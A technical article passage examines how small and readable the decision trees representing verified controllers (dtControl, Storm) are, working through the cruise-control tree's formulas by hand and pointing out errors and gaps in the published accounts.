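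Unlike earlier versions of dtControl, the tool works with the model as well as the table. It first uses Storm to compute the best possible value, then collects several optimal actions per state where it can. Next, it discards states in which the choice doesn't matter, either because the controller never reaches them or because the best and worst possible behaviour from that point on differ in value by less than the tolerance ε.

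The tool then learns a tree from the remaining states. It may stop splitting before a node is pure, and it can replace a test with a single action afterwards. Storm calculates the value of the resulting tree, and if the loss exceeds ε, the tool undoes some of these simplifications. If the tree's action is not available in the current state, the controller picks an available one at random.

In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of ending in a slide to the south. The exact tree has 33 nodes. Removing irrelevant states reduces it to 21 without loss, and allowing a tolerance of 0.001 reduces it to 5. With the 5-node tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, right to the corner and down to its target.

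Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 models and kept the smallest tree from 12 configurations for each model. This tree was always smaller than the one from dtControl 2, and more than 100 times smaller for 12 models. They regard trees with up to 15 nodes as explainable. The tool found such a tree for 15 models with no tolerance, for 28 with a tolerance of one in a million, and for 30 with a tolerance of 0.01. With the largest tolerance, 18 of the trees had a single node.

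Several of these models were also among the 28 benchmarks for quadratic trees, and two of them show a weakness of exact compression. For pnueli-zuck, the best quadratic tree has 83,219 nodes, but one simple rule is enough to reach the goal with probability 1. For ij.10, the goal of being left with a single token is reached with probability 1 whatever the controller does, yet the quadratic tree uses 141 nodes to reproduce the actions Storm happened to export.

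The tool uses axis-aligned tests, linear tests and conditions taken from the model description, but no learned quadratic formulas. It also cannot replace the quadratic tree for cruise control, because each leaf of its trees gives only one action, while the emergency braking system has to leave the driver every safe choice.

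## Whether the smaller trees are easier to read

A small tree saves memory whether or not anyone reads it. Calling it explainable assumes that people can follow a tree more easily if it has fewer nodes, that they can understand each of its tests, and that someone who understands the tree will notice when the model behind it is wrong. The last assumption matters because the safety proof covers only the model. Jüngermann and colleagues support the claim that the trees are explainable with node counts and their own reading of the trees. Neither their paper nor Jüngermann's thesis reports a test with other readers.

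### The cruise tree in full

The 11-node tree for cruise_250 has five tests and six leaves. Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and d is the distance between them. Each leaf lists the accelerations the rear car may choose.

| Test | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|
| Holding test: 0.25v² − 0.25w² − d + 4v − 3w + 11.5 ≤ 0 | minimum-speed test | {−2} |
| Minimum-speed test: v ≤ −5 | product test | top-speed test |
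| Product test: −0.333dv + w − 9 ≤ 0 | {0} | {0, 2} |
| Top-speed test: v ≤ 19 | accelerating test | {−2, 0} |
| Accelerating test: −0.25v² + 0.25w² + d − 5v + 3w − 19.5 ≤ 0 | {−2, 0} | {−2, 0, 2} |

The two long tests are easier to read with d on one side. The holding test is true if d is at least

(v² − w²)/4 + 4v − 3w + 11.5,

and the accelerating test is false if d is greater than

(v² − w²)/4 + 5v − 3w + 19.5.

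All speeds in the model are even, so v ≤ −5 can only mean the minimum speed of −6, and only a car at the top speed of 20 fails v ≤ 19. Read aloud, the tree gives these rules:

- If the distance is below the first value, brake.
- Otherwise, a car at minimum speed may hold its speed, and it may also accelerate unless the gap is tiny.
- A car at top speed may brake or hold.
- Any other car may brake or hold, and it may also accelerate if the distance is above the second value.

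If both cars are stationary, only the constants remain. The rear car must then brake, which means starting to reverse, at any distance up to 11. From 12 it may also hold its speed, and from 20 it may take any action. If both cars drive at speed 10, these two thresholds are 22 and 40. The second agrees with the earlier example, in which accelerating at a distance of 39 left the cars exactly 5 apart.

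The coefficients have a physical meaning, although the tree does not supply it. In the worst case, the front car brakes at once and keeps braking until it reaches −6. If the rear car does the same, the distance shrinks by

(v² − w²)/4 + 3(v − w),

where 3 is the number of seconds a car needs to get from 0 to −6. Holding speed for one second first costs another v + 6, because the rear car spends that second at speed v instead of −6. Accelerating first delays the braking by two seconds, one to speed up and one to return to v. This costs 2(v + 6), plus 2 for the extra speed in between. Adding these costs gives the coefficients 4 and 5 in front of v, and the constants 6 and 14. The safety distance of 5 raises the constants to 11 and 19. For even speeds all these distances are whole numbers, so the learned thresholds of 11.5 and 19.5 lie halfway between the last unsafe distance and the first safe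 one.

A reader could still misunderstand the first rule. Suppose the rear car drives at 20 towards a car reversing at 6. Even if the rear car brakes immediately, the gap shrinks by 169, so braking prevents a violation only if the gap is at least 175. The tree prescribes braking at every distance up to 200, including those below 175, where it is too late. The table omits these states because no action is safe in them, but the tree does not show where they begin.

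### Checking a threshold by hand

The safety condition on the model's web page, Aalborg University's *Safe and Optimal Cruise Control*, is that the distance stays strictly above 5. Together with the update rule, this is enough to check the tree. Suppose both cars are stationary and 20 apart. The rear car accelerates once and then brakes, while the front car brakes from the start:

| Time (seconds) | Rear car's speed | Front car's speed | Distance |
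|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 18 |
| 2 | 0 | −4 | 14 |
| 3 | −2 | −6 | 10 |
| 4 | −4 | −6 | 7 |
| 5 | −6 | −6 | 6 |

The distance shrinks by 14, from 20 to 6, which is safe. From 19 it would end at 5, which is not, so the tree is right to allow acceleration only from 20. If the rear car holds its speed for the first second instead, the distance shrinks by 6. A starting distance of 12 is then safe and 11 is not, which also matches the tree. These thresholds require the final distance to be strictly greater than the safety distance of 5. Jüngermann and colleagues write the condition as "at least" the safety distance, which would also admit 19 and 11.

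The same check exposes two mistakes in the published formulas. In the running text of both the thesis and the article, the accelerating test has the constant +19.5 instead of −19.5. With a plus sign, the test would never be true for two stationary cars, so the tree would allow the rear car to accelerate from a distance of 12, and the manoeuvre in the table would end in a collision.

The other mistake is in the handwritten formula that served as the model for the learned one. The handwritten formula comes from a graph of both cars' speeds over time, where the area between the curves is the distance lost. One of the four parts of this area, A₃, is a triangle formed when the rear car's speed rises by 2 and falls back, taking 2 seconds in total. Its area is 2, but the printed expression omits the factor of one half and gives 4. The formula therefore gives a total loss of 16 for two stationary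 cars instead of 14. A longer version in the thesis's appendix gives the correct value.

Jüngermann noticed that the constants in the learned and handwritten formulas differ slightly. The missing half explains the difference. The printed formula requires a distance of at least 21, while the corrected one, with the strict inequality, requires more than 19, which for whole numbers is the same as more than 19.5.

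Neither mistake affects the tree, since the program learned it from the table, but both are relevant to readability. The formula is short enough for a reader to find them with pencil and paper. They still went uncorrected from the 2021 thesis into the 2023 article, although the people who wrote the article knew the model well.

### From 25 terms to five

The formulas were much longer before the program simplified them. One raw formula in the thesis has 25 terms and a constant. It includes the variable echoose, a leftover of UPPAAL Stratego's internal model that never changes. The coefficient of d is −1.004058, and so is the coefficient of d multiplied by echoose, which is what one would expect if echoose is always 1. The two terms can then be added together, and likewise for the speeds. Dividing everything by the size of the combined distance coefficient gives numbers that one can compare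 with the finished tree:

| Formula | v² | w² | d | v | w | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 terms, rescaled | 0.256 | −0.249 | −1 | 3.995 | −2.995 | 11.51 |
| Holding test | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 | 4 | −3 | 11.5 |
| 9 terms, rescaled | −0.269 | 0.243 | 1 | −5.017 | 3.004 | −19.42 |
| Accelerating test | −0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | −5 | 3 | −19.5 |

The 25-term formula is clearly an early form of the holding test. The article presents the 9-term formula as the next stage of the same test, but its coefficients match the accelerating test, so it is a middle stage of that test instead. Both tests end up with five terms and a constant.

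The program gets from nine terms to five by removing d² and the products vd, wd and vw. After rescaling, none of their coefficients is larger than about 0.023, but deleting them and rounding the rest by eye would be risky. At a speed of 20, the difference between a v² coefficient of 0.269 and one of 0.25 changes the threshold by 7.5, and when both cars drive at that speed, the small vw term offsets most of the error in the squares. The program avoids this problem by training again after each deletion.

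### Formulas that stay hard to read

Even the cruise tree contains a test that makes no physical sense. The product test multiplies a distance by a speed, and its coefficient of −0.333 has no obvious origin. It works because v is always −6 on that branch, which turns −0.333dv into almost exactly 2d. The test is then simply

2d + w ≤ 9.

Since the distance is at least 6 in every safe state, this is true in only three situations: when both cars reverse at speed 6 and are 6 or 7 apart, and when the front car reverses at 4 and the distance is 6. On this branch, d and vd carry the same information, so nothing in the training favors the one a person would choose. In the 13-node tree for cruise_300, the program did find a sum of distance and speed that serves the same purpose. A further simplification step could replace any variable that is constant on a branch with its value.

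Nobody has offered such a simple reading of the tree for 10rooms, the heating controller. The tree has the minimum of 49 nodes, but its tests have up to 35 terms. It is also a chain, because each test splits off a single label, so a reader who wants to know why the controller chose one of the last labels has to work through all 24 tests. A balanced tree with the same number of leaves would need at most five tests for any state. The node count is a poor guide to readability here, and Jüngermann and colleagues describe the tree as not particularly explainable.

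For some controllers, the size of the tree is a bigger problem than its tests, and no choice of tests can make the tree short. The table for helicopter contains 238 different sets of allowed actions, so an exact tree needs at least 475 nodes. For truck_trailer, 920 sets require at least 1,839 nodes. Jüngermann suggests determinized controllers for these cases, but the determinized trees that Ashok and colleagues built in 2021 still had 123 nodes for helicopter and 31,499 for truck_trailer.

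Even with quadratic tests, only five of the 28 controllers have a tree with at most 30 nodes. Two are versions of cruise (cruise control), the only physical system with a tree this short. The other three are probabilistic models: triangle-tireworld (17 nodes), rabin (23) and firewire_abst (25).

Jüngermann and colleagues acknowledge in the article's conclusion that more complex tests reduce explainability again, and they would ideally want a program that automatically justifies the coefficients of each formula. The explanation of the 4 and the 5 in the cruise tree is such a justification, but a person who knew the equations of motion had to work it out. Jüngermann suggests using the learned formula as a target, since the search through the equations of motion might succeed if it could work from both ends towards a known result.

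Until then, users of dtControl 2.0 can choose the test at each node themselves, preferring one that makes sense even if another has a lower impurity. The handmade cruise tree of Ashok and colleagues also has 11 nodes, but its tests contain a named quantity, the time until the front car reaches its minimum speed. This gives a reader a clue about where the formula comes from, which the learned polynomial does not.

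### Faults found in the cruise model

The best evidence that readable trees help people find mistakes comes from the cruise model, but the published accounts are hard to reconcile. Ashok and colleagues found a bug in 2020, and the 2023 article repairs a sensor-range fault. In a third account, from 2021, Ashok and colleagues wrote that the 11-node tree was so explainable that it had led them to a bug, which they did not describe.

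A short calculation confirms the sensor-range fault. In the old version, a rear car at speed 20 could suddenly detect a car 200 ahead reversing at speed 10. Braking from 20 to −10 shortens the gap by (20 + 10)²/4 = 225, so a collision is unavoidable. With a minimum speed of −6 and a range of 250, the gap shrinks by 169, which leaves a distance of 81. The cruise_300 version keeps the minimum speed of −10 but extends the range to 300, which leaves a distance of 75.

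The 2020 bug may well be the same one. In both cases, the car slowed down when the car in front was far away, and the cruise table in the 2020 paper has 295,615 states, the same number as the faulty version in the 2023 article. But the article does not link the two, and the slowdown in 2020 could have had another cause. The smallest cruise tree in the 2020 results has three nodes. If it behaves like the three-node tree for cruise_250, it brakes at every distance, and determinization would produce this behaviour even in a correct model.

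The 2021 report is harder to interpret. A tree that keeps every safe action is better evidence, because if it allows only braking at a large distance, the other actions are unsafe in the model. However, the report's handmade tree has speed limits of −6 and 14. With those limits, the gap shrinks by only 100 in the worst emergency stop, so a sensor range of 200 would be enough. That tree therefore seems to describe a different version of the model from the one with the sensor-range fault.

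The repaired tree does show how reading can help. In the table of tests above, a greater distance can only move a state to a leaf with more allowed actions. A reader can confirm this from the signs in front of d, since v is negative in the product test. The sensor-range fault would break this pattern, because a car that may drive at full speed at a distance of 150 has to slow down near 200. The same check in the 869-node tree would mean comparing hundreds of leaves.

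Once somebody has thought of this property, a program could check it directly on the table, without any tree. UPPAAL can also plot the smallest safe distance for each relative speed. The advantage of a readable tree is that it may reveal behaviour nobody thought to ask about. So far, the evidence for this is mainly the cruise model, read by researchers who had built the tool and worked with the model for years. Ashok and colleagues mention one other case, in manufacturing, but they cite a private communication and give no details.
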